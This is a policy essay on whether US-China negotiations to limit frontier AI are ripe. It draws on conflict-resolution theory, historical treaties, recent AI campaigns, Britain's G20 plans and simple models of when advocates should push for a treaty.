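An outsider could argue that the race is already deadlocked. For at least a year, Chinese models have trailed American ones, and recent estimates mostly put the gap at around six or seven months, despite American export controls and record spending.

The two countries' leaders don't seem ready to negotiate limits. Trump says that whoever wins with AI wins, and he was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reports. China still officially aims to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its state media claimed in July that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing.

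Both leaders have also talked about safety. Trump has spoken of "joint guardrails", and Xi of keeping AI under human control. But a government can want protection against accidents and still expect to win the AI race, and neither government has offered to limit its own most capable systems.

Zartman and de Soto consider a failed escalation the clearest evidence of a stalemate. In the AI race, escalation means building more data centres, training larger models or tightening export controls, and both governments still expect these steps to work. That could change if the gap between the two countries stayed the same through another two years of heavy spending. It could also change if each country could use AI to cripple the other's infrastructure and a lead of a few months no longer made either safer.

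### Does the race hurt now?

So far, competition in AI has hurt the United States very little. Trump treats the industry's record spending as prosperity. The sharpest loss, the November sell-off, came from fears that data-centre construction would slow down, so it discourages restraint.

China has more to complain about than the United States because it cannot buy the best chips. But it blames American export controls rather than the race itself, and has responded by building its own supply. The AI break-ins of 2026 were alarming, but they did far less harm than the wars on which Zartman based his theory.

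A conflict can also be deadlocked without hurting anyone much. Zartman calls this a "soft, stable, self-serving stalemate" and says it puts no pressure on leaders, who can keep their options open and avoid a risky decision. The AI race is probably even more comfortable for Washington, which thinks it is winning.

Most of the pain is therefore predicted, which Zartman allows for. He thinks white South Africans negotiated in the early 1990s because they saw a catastrophe coming, not because of the casualties they had already suffered. But Pruitt describes revolts in the black townships, repeated strikes and a financial crisis caused by foreign sanctions. White leaders were predicting that existing troubles would get worse, which is easier to imagine than a loss of control over AI.

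The ozone talks are a closer match. In January 1985 an American delegate warned that "the margin of error between complacency and catastrophe is too small for comfort", which Zartman and de Soto quote as a sign that a government felt stuck and in danger. The forecast was enough to move the United States, but cutting CFCs was cheap and would have paid off even if no other country had joined. In neither case did rivals give up something as valuable as AI because of a forecast alone.

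### Is there a way out that both could check?

Rivals need to expect concessions in return before they will make their own. The United States and China have that expectation in trade, where a new Board of Trade is to settle tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to The Straits Times. Each side can see what tariffs the other charges, but it can't see whether the other has stopped training a more capable AI model, and the tools that could show this are still prototypes.

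A limit would also have to appeal to both sides for its own sake. The forum post *Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that AI would bring similar economic gains whether countries developed it together or alone, but that cooperation would be far less risky. If leaders believed this, a joint limit would be the kind of enticing opportunity Zartman describes. The post gives no figures, though, and the November sell-off suggests that investors expect restraint to be expensive.

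The negotiators must also be able to deliver what they agree to. Zartman originally included this in his definition of ripeness, and he still considers it necessary for productive talks. Trump can open an incident line on his own authority, but a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and the next president could withdraw from it, as happened with the Paris Agreement.

Pruitt's three main cases suggest another obstacle. In South Africa and in the Israeli-Palestinian talks near Oslo, each side needed the other's help. Israel, for example, wanted the Palestine Liberation Organization to hold back more radical groups, and the organisation needed Israel's cooperation to govern any territory. Their representatives met in person and got on well. Israel sent diplomats to Oslo after about four months, and the South African government was ready to negotiate after three years. In Northern Ireland,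 the British government only needed the Irish Republican Army to stop attacking. The two sides passed messages through intermediaries for about nine years before formal talks.

A limit on AI capability looks more like Northern Ireland, because each country mainly wants the other to stop. An incident line is more like the other two cases. If an American AI agent got into a Chinese power grid, Beijing would need information that only the Americans had, and the same would be true in reverse. Three cases are too few to predict how long talks about AI would take, but they suggest that the first agreements will be ones in which each side supplies something the other needs.

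### Which agreements are ripe?

| Agreement | Does going without it worry both sides? | Do both expect a deal to work? | Ripe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Yes, either could mistake an accident for an attack | Yes, they agreed on one in September | Yes |
| Common testing standards | Somewhat | For exchanging methods, but not for binding rules | For exploratory talks |
| Limits on capability | Some experts and company heads, but neither government enough to stop | No | No |

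An incident channel requires neither country to give up any capability, so the two only have to settle its details. If Greig's result about wars also holds for AI, a quick agreement on a channel would be weak evidence about whether the wider rivalry will ease.

The two countries' readiness to negotiate over testing is harder to judge. Bessent, who expects the two sides to exchange testing methods, said in November that they would need "to engage in new areas of risk management" as AI advances. Yet neither country suffers much today from having different standards, and a shared standard could cost their companies money by delaying releases. A joint test of one model would be a good sign of progress, because each side would have to trust the other's results.

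Negotiations over capability limits have none of the elements of ripeness. Pruitt's theory gives slightly more reason for hope, because readiness can grow on one side at a time. Motivation is probably rising among American company heads and voters, though not yet in the White House. Optimism is even lower, but better inspection tools could raise it without a disaster happening first.

### What can outsiders do before the moment is ripe?

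Critics of ripeness theory worry that it gives diplomats an excuse for inaction. Crocker insisted that a lack of ripeness is no reason to "walk away and do nothing". A mediator can try to ripen a conflict by making the stalemate more painful or more obvious, or can stay in contact with both sides until they are ready.

Outsiders sometimes use force to make a conflict ripe for negotiation. NATO's bombing of Serb positions in 1995 helped to create the stalemate that ended the Bosnian war. Nobody could do that to the United States and China, and making the AI race more painful would also make it more dangerous. Zartman recognises the general problem and calls the ripe moment "the godchild of brinkmanship". Pressure can also harden resistance. During the hostage crisis that began in 1979, Iran's leaders took American pressure as proof that they were right to resist. Beijing already calls American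 chip controls coercion, so tighter controls could easily have the same effect.

*Fostering Ripeness in Seemingly Intractable Conflict* (Coleman, 2000) reports an experiment in which removing obstacles to peace made people more committed to de-escalation than pushing for a particular outcome did. If governments respond in the same way, which is a big assumption, countries such as Finland and Singapore could achieve more by trying out inspections in their own data centres than by demanding a treaty.

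Private talks may also help. In all three of Pruitt's cases, optimism grew mainly through secret contacts, and academics close to their governments did much of the early work at Oslo and in South Africa. Each peace process also had at least two channels. When a reporter exposed the one between British intelligence and the Irish republicans, the other, which ran through a longer chain of intermediaries, kept working. The US-China dialogue on AI depends heavily on the trade talks, so a separate channel between scientists or testing institutes would be useful if the tariff truce collapsed in January.

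Richard Haass, an American diplomat who published a book on ripeness in 1990, warned that premature efforts can do harm. Schrodt and colleagues found some evidence for this in West Africa, where conflict tended to worsen just after negotiations and then decline. The talks may not have caused the fighting, though, since the parties may have met because they saw it coming. Zartman and de Soto also warn that if a more conciliatory leader takes over and no talks follow, the policy can swing back and the opportunity can disappear. For AI, the greatest danger is that one side publicly rejects a formal proposal for inspections. Quiet work on how inspectors would check a data centre carries much less risk, and both governments would need the results before they could see a way out.

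## Do early pushes for a treaty build momentum or use up political capital?

Experts can work quietly on inspections without giving any government a proposal to reject. But a public campaign for a treaty will probably fail at first if neither Washington nor Beijing wants one yet, so the case for campaigning early depends on whether that failure would help or hurt the next attempt.

Suppose advocates who wait for a better moment have a 30% chance of getting a treaty. If they push now, they have only a 5% chance, but they can try again later. A first failure might raise the later chance to 40%, because officials have learned the subject. The overall chance is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.40, or 43%. If the failure instead lowers the later chance to 20%, because governments have stopped listening, the overall chance is 24%. Pushing now is better than waiting only if the later chance stays above about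 26% after a failure.

The less likely an early push is to succeed, the more it matters how failure would affect later attempts. If an early push has a 1% chance of success, and failure would lower the chance of a later treaty even from 30% to 29%, waiting is the better choice. This calculation treats early and late treaties as equally useful, so someone who expects verification to get harder should accept a larger drop in the chance of a later treaty.

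### Agreeing on little first

The usual model for an early push is the framework convention, a treaty in which states agree on aims, research and regular meetings but leave the limits to later agreements called protocols. In the ozone talks, the United States and its allies wanted to ban CFCs in spray cans, while the European Community preferred a cap on production. Neither side gave way, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 set no limits on any gases. The conference asked the UN's environment programme to restart talks on a protocol, with a target date of 1987.

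In *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, gives much of the credit for what followed to informal workshops in 1986, where he says officials and scientists went through the data without having to defend a national position. States signed the Montreal Protocol 30 months after the Vienna Convention. The protocol allowed a two-thirds majority of members, accounting for at least half of consumption, to speed up the cuts for everyone without a new round of ratification. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and two years later rich countries moved their own date to 1996.

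The convention may not deserve much of the credit, because scientists reported the loss of Antarctic ozone two months after the signing, and the United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone. Other framework agreements have mixed records.

| Subject | Framework agreement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Air pollution in Europe and North America | 1979 | Eight protocols by 1999, several with binding cuts |
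| Ozone | 1985 | Binding cuts in 1987, phase-out of CFCs agreed in 1990 |
| Climate | 1992 | Binding cuts for rich countries in 1997, national targets from 2015 |
| Tobacco | 2003 | One protocol, on smuggling, in 2012 |

Two political science studies cast doubt on the idea that starting broad and weak generally helps. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom used a model to find that a group that begins with the keenest states and admits others gradually will often end up cooperating more deeply than one that admits every state at the start. In *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design* (2000), Downs, Kyle Danish and Barsoom examined actual environmental agreements and found little support for the idea that soft, inclusive agreements deepen more than others.

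That advice fits AI poorly because the governments keenest on limits, such as Finland's, mostly have no frontier developers. A group that started with them would agree quickly but constrain almost no one.

### When the first attempt does damage

In the autumn of 1997, the White House campaigned for a climate treaty ahead of the Kyoto talks. *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming on American public opinion* (2000), by Jon Krosnick, Allyson Holbrook and Penny Visser, compared national surveys from before and after the campaign. Average opinion hardly moved, but strong Democrats shifted towards the administration and strong Republicans away from it. Opponents had organised earlier. In 1989, a year after governments created the IPCC, American companies formed the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against binding cuts.

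Most of the evidence that false alarms weaken later warnings comes from weather forecasting. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, found that American tornadoes killed more people where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. Governments reading an open letter are not much like households that hear a siren several times a year, but the result makes it harder to dismiss the worry that false alarms damage credibility.

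A weak agreement can also reduce demand for a strong one. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests in 1954, and campaigners in many countries took up the cause because of radioactive fallout. The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in 1963 banned tests everywhere except underground. Public fear of fallout faded, and testing continued below ground, where about three quarters of all nuclear tests have taken place. In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer lists the treaty among several reasons why Americans lost interest in nuclear weapons for most of the next two decades. A ban on all tests did not open for signature until 1996 and has still not taken effect.

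The treaty did stop most of the fallout, though, so whether 1963 counts as a failure depends on what the campaigners wanted.

In 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch made the earliest proposal for nuclear control, an international authority over atomic energy with inspections and punishments that no country could veto. The United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, revived the idea of international inspection, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on it from 1970, but by then five states had the bomb. The plan's failure evidently didn't discredit inspection, and it may have made little difference either way, because the Soviet programme was already under way.

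### Do extreme demands help moderate ones?

Some campaigners ask for a ban because they think it will make testing rules look reasonable by comparison. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect. The effect can also be negative, if the most extreme group makes the whole movement look unreasonable.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how radical groups affect support for moderate ones in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). In two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate, participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. The researchers varied whether the second group had radical aims and whether it used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Support for the moderate group rose when the other group used radical tactics, because the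 moderates seemed less radical by comparison. Radical aims alone did not produce the effect.

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the protest (*Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, 2024). Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from about 50% to 53%, and people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to warm to Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group of people who missed the news, so something else that month could explain part of this small increase.

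Open letters that demand a ban on superintelligence combine radical aims with very polite tactics. The experimental evidence suggests that this combination does not help moderates. The studies also measure public opinion of an organisation, which is very different from a finance ministry's willingness to sign a treaty.

### Four campaigns for limits on AI

| Campaign | What it called for | What happened afterwards |
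|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems stronger than GPT-4 | No developer paused. Britain hosted the Bletchley summit in November |
| Call for red lines, September 2025 | An international agreement on forbidden uses and behaviours by the end of 2026 | No agreement by early December 2026. Twenty-two leaders called for mandatory testing |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it | No ban |
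| Miotti's essay, June 2026 | An international ban | No ban. Britain proposed four "guardrails" in November |

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter has the best claim to having had an effect. A week after its publication, the British government set out a light-touch approach to AI with no new regulator. Ten weeks after that, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a global summit on AI safety. But in between, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers, the heads of the leading AI companies visited Downing Street, and many of the same people signed a one-sentence statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 shortly before the letter, alarming many people who never read the letter. Nobody can say how much the letter contributed to Sunak's change of mind.

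The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 also damaged its signatories' credibility somewhat. Elon Musk signed it two weeks after incorporating an AI company. Developers have since trained far stronger systems without a catastrophe, so opponents can present the letter as a false alarm, although it was a call for precaution and contained no prediction of disaster within six months.

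Of the four, only the call for red lines set a deadline. More than 200 public figures launched it during the UN General Assembly and gave governments until the end of 2026. A year later, in the same week of the General Assembly, Finland's president launched the leaders' call for control of frontier AI. The two calls may be connected, but the leaders cited that summer's break-ins by AI agents as their reason to act.

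The October 2025 statement drew support from both American parties. Its backers included Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, according to Miotti's essay in Persuasion. The essay also reports that more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have warned of extinction and want binding limits. So the campaigns have not obviously made the issue partisan, but that risk has grown since, because Trump calls warnings about existential danger a "HOAX" and several Democrats won in November by promising closer regulation.

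### Why the summits moved from safety to investment

The Paris summit of February 2025 may show that the early push for safety caused a backlash. JD Vance said there that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", so at least one powerful government was either reacting to the earlier campaign or using it as a contrast to its own position.

Trump's election can't be the whole reason the summits' agenda widened. France had already renamed its event the AI Action Summit and added jobs, culture and public-interest uses to the agenda during 2024, before Trump won. Emmanuel Macron also wanted to attract investors, and he announced €109 billion of planned investment in French AI around the summit. Far more countries signed in Paris and Delhi than at Bletchley, and many of the newcomers have no frontier developers and want access to the technology.

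The G20 is a rough comparison because it never had a safety phase to react against. Its leaders' November 2025 Johannesburg declaration still treated AI mainly as a means of inclusive development, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, and the United States took no part in it. Wider membership probably explains more of the summits' change than any backlash does. The American election explains most of the rest, although Vance might have had less to campaign against if advocates had talked less about catastrophe.

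### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain is now trying an early push. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, told the UN in September that he would make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that he cited the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups agreed on principles that each country then applied. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that he wanted leaders to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit in that city. International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* gives the summit dates as 27 and 28 November 2027.

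His starting point is four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

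None of these would cap capability or compute. Even if leaders made them legally binding, which Burnham has not promised, the compact would only impose duties on developers.

The plan does owe something to the push of 2023. Burnham based his warning on a letter from the AI Security Institute, which The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* traces to the Bletchley summit. He credits Sunak with founding the institute in the transcript published in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). In the letter, the institute warns that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, though the institute remains "highly uncertain". The institute is also writing the technical standards that Britain wants G20 members to discuss, and plans to publish details before the Miami summit. Its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart,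 which gets roughly $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

This link is easier to follow than the one between the pause letter and Bletchley, because the institute's own document changed what a prime minister said. Accounts of Burnham's conversion do not mention open letters. Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that Burnham did not treat AI as a priority before he took office. The fullest account of his change of mind is a Politico analysis, relayed by the Greek news site Enikos. His aides mention a growing number of reports on how fast AI was advancing, and conversations with Macron, the Canadian prime minister Mark Carney, intelligence officials and King Charles. One source says that the cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry in late November, which the government thinks AI tools assisted,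 persuaded him that things were getting serious.

### Who has to agree

The G20 works by consensus, so both Washington and Beijing can block the compact. The United States already has the text it wanted. All 20 members, including China and Russia, backed the September principles, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026), and leaders are due to adopt them in Miami. Stan points out that a communiqué that omits AI governance supports the argument that AI doesn't need governing. Burnham's guardrails do not require a new regulator, so they are formally compatible with the American text.

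Companies would have to cooperate too. Burnham asked them to be open, and he says some people in the laboratories told him that governments needed to intervene. Yet Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from the British institute, although the company's chief executive is among the most vocal advocates of outside evaluation. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, also told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence.

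China's position is less clear. An incident-reporting rule would fit one of the topics Yuyuan Tantian listed for the November dialogue with Washington, but Beijing prefers the UN to the G20 as the main forum.

### A year of private talks

According to the Politico analysis, Burnham will probably avoid any substantive move in Miami and begin private talks aimed at a deal a year later. The American hosts have scheduled no separate session on technology, and the war in Ukraine is likely to dominate because Trump has invited Russia. Jonathan Black, a former G20 negotiator for British prime ministers, says officials usually settle the outline of a summit's agreement at meetings in December or January and then in March. Few people in London seem to know yet what form the compact would take.

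Keeping quiet makes tactical sense. A formal proposal in Miami would invite Trump to reject it in front of the other leaders, and Britain would then spend its presidency trying to reverse a public refusal. In private, officials can find out which guardrail Washington objects to least.

The drawback is time. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham accepts the world cannot wait for the November 2027 summit, and Politico quotes him as saying that would be too late to agree on safeguards. Some British officials therefore want to start with technical standards that AI companies could largely police themselves and leave any formal global agreement for later. Andrew Strait, who worked at the institute until August, thinks fully developed standards would take years.

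The comparison with 2008 does not help Burnham much here. G20 leaders met in Washington that November, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and by April 2009 they had agreed to create the Financial Stability Board. They moved fast because the crisis had already happened. Britain is asking for a similar effort before a crisis, so its plan is closer to Vienna than to the bank rescues. Critics at home doubt that Britain is ready for either kind of effort. Politico quotes a Labour MP who calls the approach a mess and says that Beijing and Washington have no idea what Britain wants.

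Britain's record is also mixed. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham described the country as an "honest broker" with ties to the EU, the United States and China. But less than two years ago Britain refused to sign the Paris statement that China and France supported, a decision that *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (Full Fact, 2025) criticised at the time.

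An early push for a treaty is most likely to do harm by producing something weak that looks like progress. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, name the "hollowness" of new mechanisms as one of two main risks for global AI governance, along with a split between G7 and Chinese standards. On 4 December King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace, with executives from Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies present. Under the principles, developers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that the principles were not designed to shape future regulation.

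Britain is putting an international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from MPs (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). The ozone talks benefited from the opposite order, because national rules already threatened American producers. A British law would put less pressure on the AI industry, which is based mostly in the United States, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A bill would also give the government an achievement for 2027 if the compact fails.

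## When should governments and advocates push, on each view?

Burnham is putting off his formal request for a year because he expects better odds later. Whether this delay makes sense depends on the odds now and later, the damage a refusal would do, and how much good a late agreement could still do.

Let an early agreement be worth 1 and a late one be worth d, so d = 0.8 means that a late agreement does 80% as much good. Advocates who wait have a chance q of a late agreement, so waiting is worth dq. An early push succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the later chance becomes q′, so pushing early is worth p + (1 − p)dq′. Pushing is better than waiting if

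p + (1 − p)dq′ > dq.

Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 − dq′) > d(q − q′), or

p > d(q − q′)/(1 − dq′).

The top of the fraction is what failure costs, and the bottom is how much better success is than failure.

Suppose, for illustration, that an early push has a 5% chance of success, that d is 0.8, and that failure cuts the later chance by a fifth.

| | Later chance is good | Window is closing |
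|---|---|---|
| Later chance after waiting (q) | 30% | 10% |
| Later chance after a failed push (q′) | 24% | 8% |
| Chance of success needed to justify pushing | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| Value of waiting | 0.240 | 0.080 |
| Value of pushing now | 0.232 | 0.111 |

The same push is slightly worse than waiting in one case and clearly better in the other, because someone who thinks the window is closing has less to lose from a failure. If the chance of cooperation later is 30%, a push with a 5% chance of success is worth making only if failure would lower that later chance by less than five percentage points. If the later chance is 10%, the push would be worthwhile even if failure cut it to 4%.

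If failure builds momentum, q′ is higher than q and the threshold is negative, so even a push with no chance of success is worth making. Suppose failure raises the later chance of success from 30% to 36%. Pushing is then worth 0.324, compared with 0.240 for waiting. The record of failed campaigns is too mixed to show which effect is more common.

In the left-hand column, pushing is the better choice if a late agreement keeps less than about 69% of an early one's value. But a late agreement could be worth more than an early one, because in Gan's model a pause that starts too soon may run out before the most dangerous stage. If a late agreement is worth 1.2 times as much as an early one (d = 1.2), the threshold in that column rises to 10%.

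Different advocates can reach different answers with the same formula. An open letter might have a 0.5% chance of success and reduce a later 30% chance by 0.2 percentage points, which makes it worth writing. A formal proposal that Trump rejects in front of other leaders could reduce that later chance by far more. So campaigners can reasonably speak out while a minister who agrees with them keeps quiet, unless the letters together start a partisan fight.

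### Halt soon, or sign in 2029?

Scher and colleagues at MIRI set no date for their proposed halt, but they want it as soon as governments are willing. They say nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so they would stop all work that advances general AI. They also want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterward governments would have to control how people use it as well as how developers train new ones, which requires more intrusive inspections. Large secret government AI facilities probably don't exist yet, but they may once governments understand the stakes.

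They accept that the political will is missing, so they sketch six stages they call hypothetical. In the first, the United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. In the second, they open secure channels, tell each other about large training runs in advance and confidentially disclose their most consequential systems each year. The third stage is negotiations on a cap, and the fourth is the full agreement. The September incident line resembles the secure channels in the second stage, but without the disclosures.

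The stages have no dates, but monitoring would expand quickly once the full agreement took effect. Inspectors would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding every cluster above the 16-chip limit would take two years. To meet that schedule, governments would need to track the larger clusters before signing.

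The AI Futures Project set the deal in its scenario in 2029 for political reasons. Its director, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, explained on the Lawfare podcast in August 2026 that AI is the dominant issue of the 2028 presidential election in the scenario, and the winner then acts. Without a deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, countries would first declare their compute and briefly pause training, then negotiate at length and resume training under transparency rules. A longer pause would come in 2035, when AI is roughly at the level of top human experts.

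The project doesn't recommend pausing for decades because it expects any deal to decay. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, gives three reasons:

1. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after about two years.
2. Inspectors would miss an estimated 1.5% of chips, and a secret project using them could become dangerous after more than a decade.
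3. Hardware and algorithms will improve until small computers can train dangerous systems.

Scher and colleagues worry about the same improvements, but they would restrict research to make the halt last. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let the United States and China raise a shared ceiling on capability, then use expert-level AI to work out how to make more powerful systems safe. The project expects to keep these systems under control in guarded data centres, but Scher and colleagues doubt that early ones would be controllable. If they are right, Plan A would create the danger it is meant to prevent, but if they are wrong, their halt would have to last much longer than necessary.

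Neither group is certain of its timetable. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* discussion, Kokotajlo says that Plan S, a much longer shutdown, "might even be better than Plan A". Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that *AI 2040*'s authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

Kokotajlo's own forecast also undermines the 2029 date. His median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, so on his view a deal in 2029 has about an even chance of coming after automation. If a deal after automation were worthless, d would be about 0.5, the threshold in the left-hand column would fall from 5.9% to 3.4%, and the 5% push would be worth making. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret having nothing important happen before the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

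### How exit clauses change the price of signing early

Finke compared the exit terms of eight treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. The terms mostly cover individual states that want to leave before then. The lack of such conditions matters more for AI because, under most proposals to limit it, development would eventually resume.

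Finke grades several possible conditions for relaxing the limits. A fixed date is easy to check but has little to do with whether the danger has fallen. Incidents are fairly easy to count, but someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause them deliberately, and a quiet period under the limits is weak evidence that AI would be safe without them. Progress in safety research tracks the danger best, but there is no agreed way to measure it.

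Finke therefore leaves the conditions to a new organisation, which would have five years to propose them while the limits were already in force. This would reverse the order in the Vienna Convention. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

A review makes signing early less risky for a sceptical government. Suppose the government sees a 20% chance that advanced AI is dangerous enough to need limits, and will learn the truth after five years. The limits impose a loss of 1 unit a year either way and bring a benefit of 3 units a year if the danger is real. A 15-year treaty with no exit is then worth 15 × (0.2 × 3 − 1) = −6 units, so the government refuses.

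If the government can leave after five years, it expects to lose 2 in that time. It then stays for the other ten years only if the danger is real, which is worth 0.2 × 10 × (3 − 1) = 4, so the treaty is worth 2 overall. Waiting would avoid the early loss, and would be worth 4 if the government were sure to get the same treaty in year five. It should therefore sign early only if it thinks its chance of getting the treaty later is below 50%.

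This flexibility makes an agreement less valuable to advocates because it expires. If a five-year agreement is worth 70% as much as a permanent one, then in the 30% case it is the better request only if it is at least about 1.6 times as likely to be accepted. The parties must also renew it later, when agreement may be harder, so anyone who believes the window is closing should worry about what happens if the parties disagree at the end of the term.

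| | Scher and colleagues | AI Futures Project | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | As soon as governments are willing | Deal in 2029, long pause from 2035 | No date |
| Length | Unlimited | Pause until 2040, or longer if safety problems remain | 5 years, with a possible 2 more |
| If the parties disagree about changing it | Limits stay | The pause can continue | Limits can end |
| Leaving | 12 months' notice, and the state gives up its large chip clusters | New data centres are destroyed if the deal collapses | 4 months' notice, after extraordinary events |

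Scher and colleagues propose a review conference every three years, but loosening the main terms would require consensus on a council that starts with the United States and China. A state that left would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other members could still act against it, with military force as a last resort. These terms protect the agreement well, but they offer almost nothing to the sceptical government in the example, which wants to be able to resume development if AI turns out to be safe.

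The AI Futures Project's exit terms target the growth of compute that shortens the life of Gan's agreement. If the deal collapsed, each side would lose the data centres it had built since signing, so the race would restart from roughly where it stopped. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways to do this. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's data centres, or the Americans could build theirs in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war. Companies would probably demand compensation in advance for investing in data centres that a foreign government could switch off.

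### What is worth doing on either view

If a later agreement has value d, preparation that raises its chance by x is worth dx to someone who waits. It is worth (1 − p)dx to someone who pushes now with a chance p of success, because the later chance matters only if the push fails. When p is 5%, the second value is only 5% lower than the first. People who disagree about when to push should therefore roughly agree on the value of preparation.

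| Action | If the window is closing | If agreement will get easier |
|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Worth doing | Worth doing |
| A working incident line | Worth doing | Worth doing |
| Recording where large chip clusters are | Worth doing, and easier now | Worth doing |
| A treaty text ready for negotiators | Worth doing | Worth doing |
| Limited first agreements | Worth doing unless they replace something stronger | Worth doing |
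| A formal proposal for a cap now | Yes | No, unless failure would build momentum |
| An immediate halt to frontier training | Yes | No |

The case for verification research is the strongest. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One way would be to install purpose-built hardware in data centres and set up a shared, mutually verified data centre that can check computations without exposing private information. The paper finds the prospects much worse for detailed rules on mobile devices such as weapons, where the political obstacles are severe. If "a few years" means three, a government that wants to sign an agreement in 2029 needs to start funding verification research now.

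A government that wants a halt sooner needs a way to verify it in existing data centres. MIRI's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that operators could install quickly in them. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo's team estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that it would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. These costs are small by the industry's standards, but they are estimates for tools that are still prototypes.

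Governments that never agree on a cap could still use the same tools to check a weaker agreement, such as a testing rule of the kind Bessent and Burnham have discussed. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists claims that a verification system could check, including whether a developer ran specified safety tests and how much compute it used.

Both camps also have reason to prepare a treaty text. Scher and colleagues want one ready for when leaders decide to act, and Astral Codex Ten cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in crises, when the advantage goes to whoever already has a workable plan. A government that intends to wait should also decide in advance which events would make it act, or it could find a reason to wait after every incident.

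### Could modest steps get in the way?

Some campaigners think modest steps do harm. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* argues that export controls and testing before release "fall far short" of the threat. A government that adopted them could tell worried voters it had dealt with AI, much as the partial nuclear test ban reassured the public in 1963.

Suppose a modest agreement is worth 5% as much as an early full treaty, and a full treaty would later replace it. If the chance of a later full treaty is 30%, the modest agreement is worth having unless it lowers that chance below about 25%. If the chance is only 10%, the modest agreement is worth having unless it lowers that chance below 4%. People who think the window is closing should therefore worry less about reducing the chance of a later treaty, because they don't expect one anyway.

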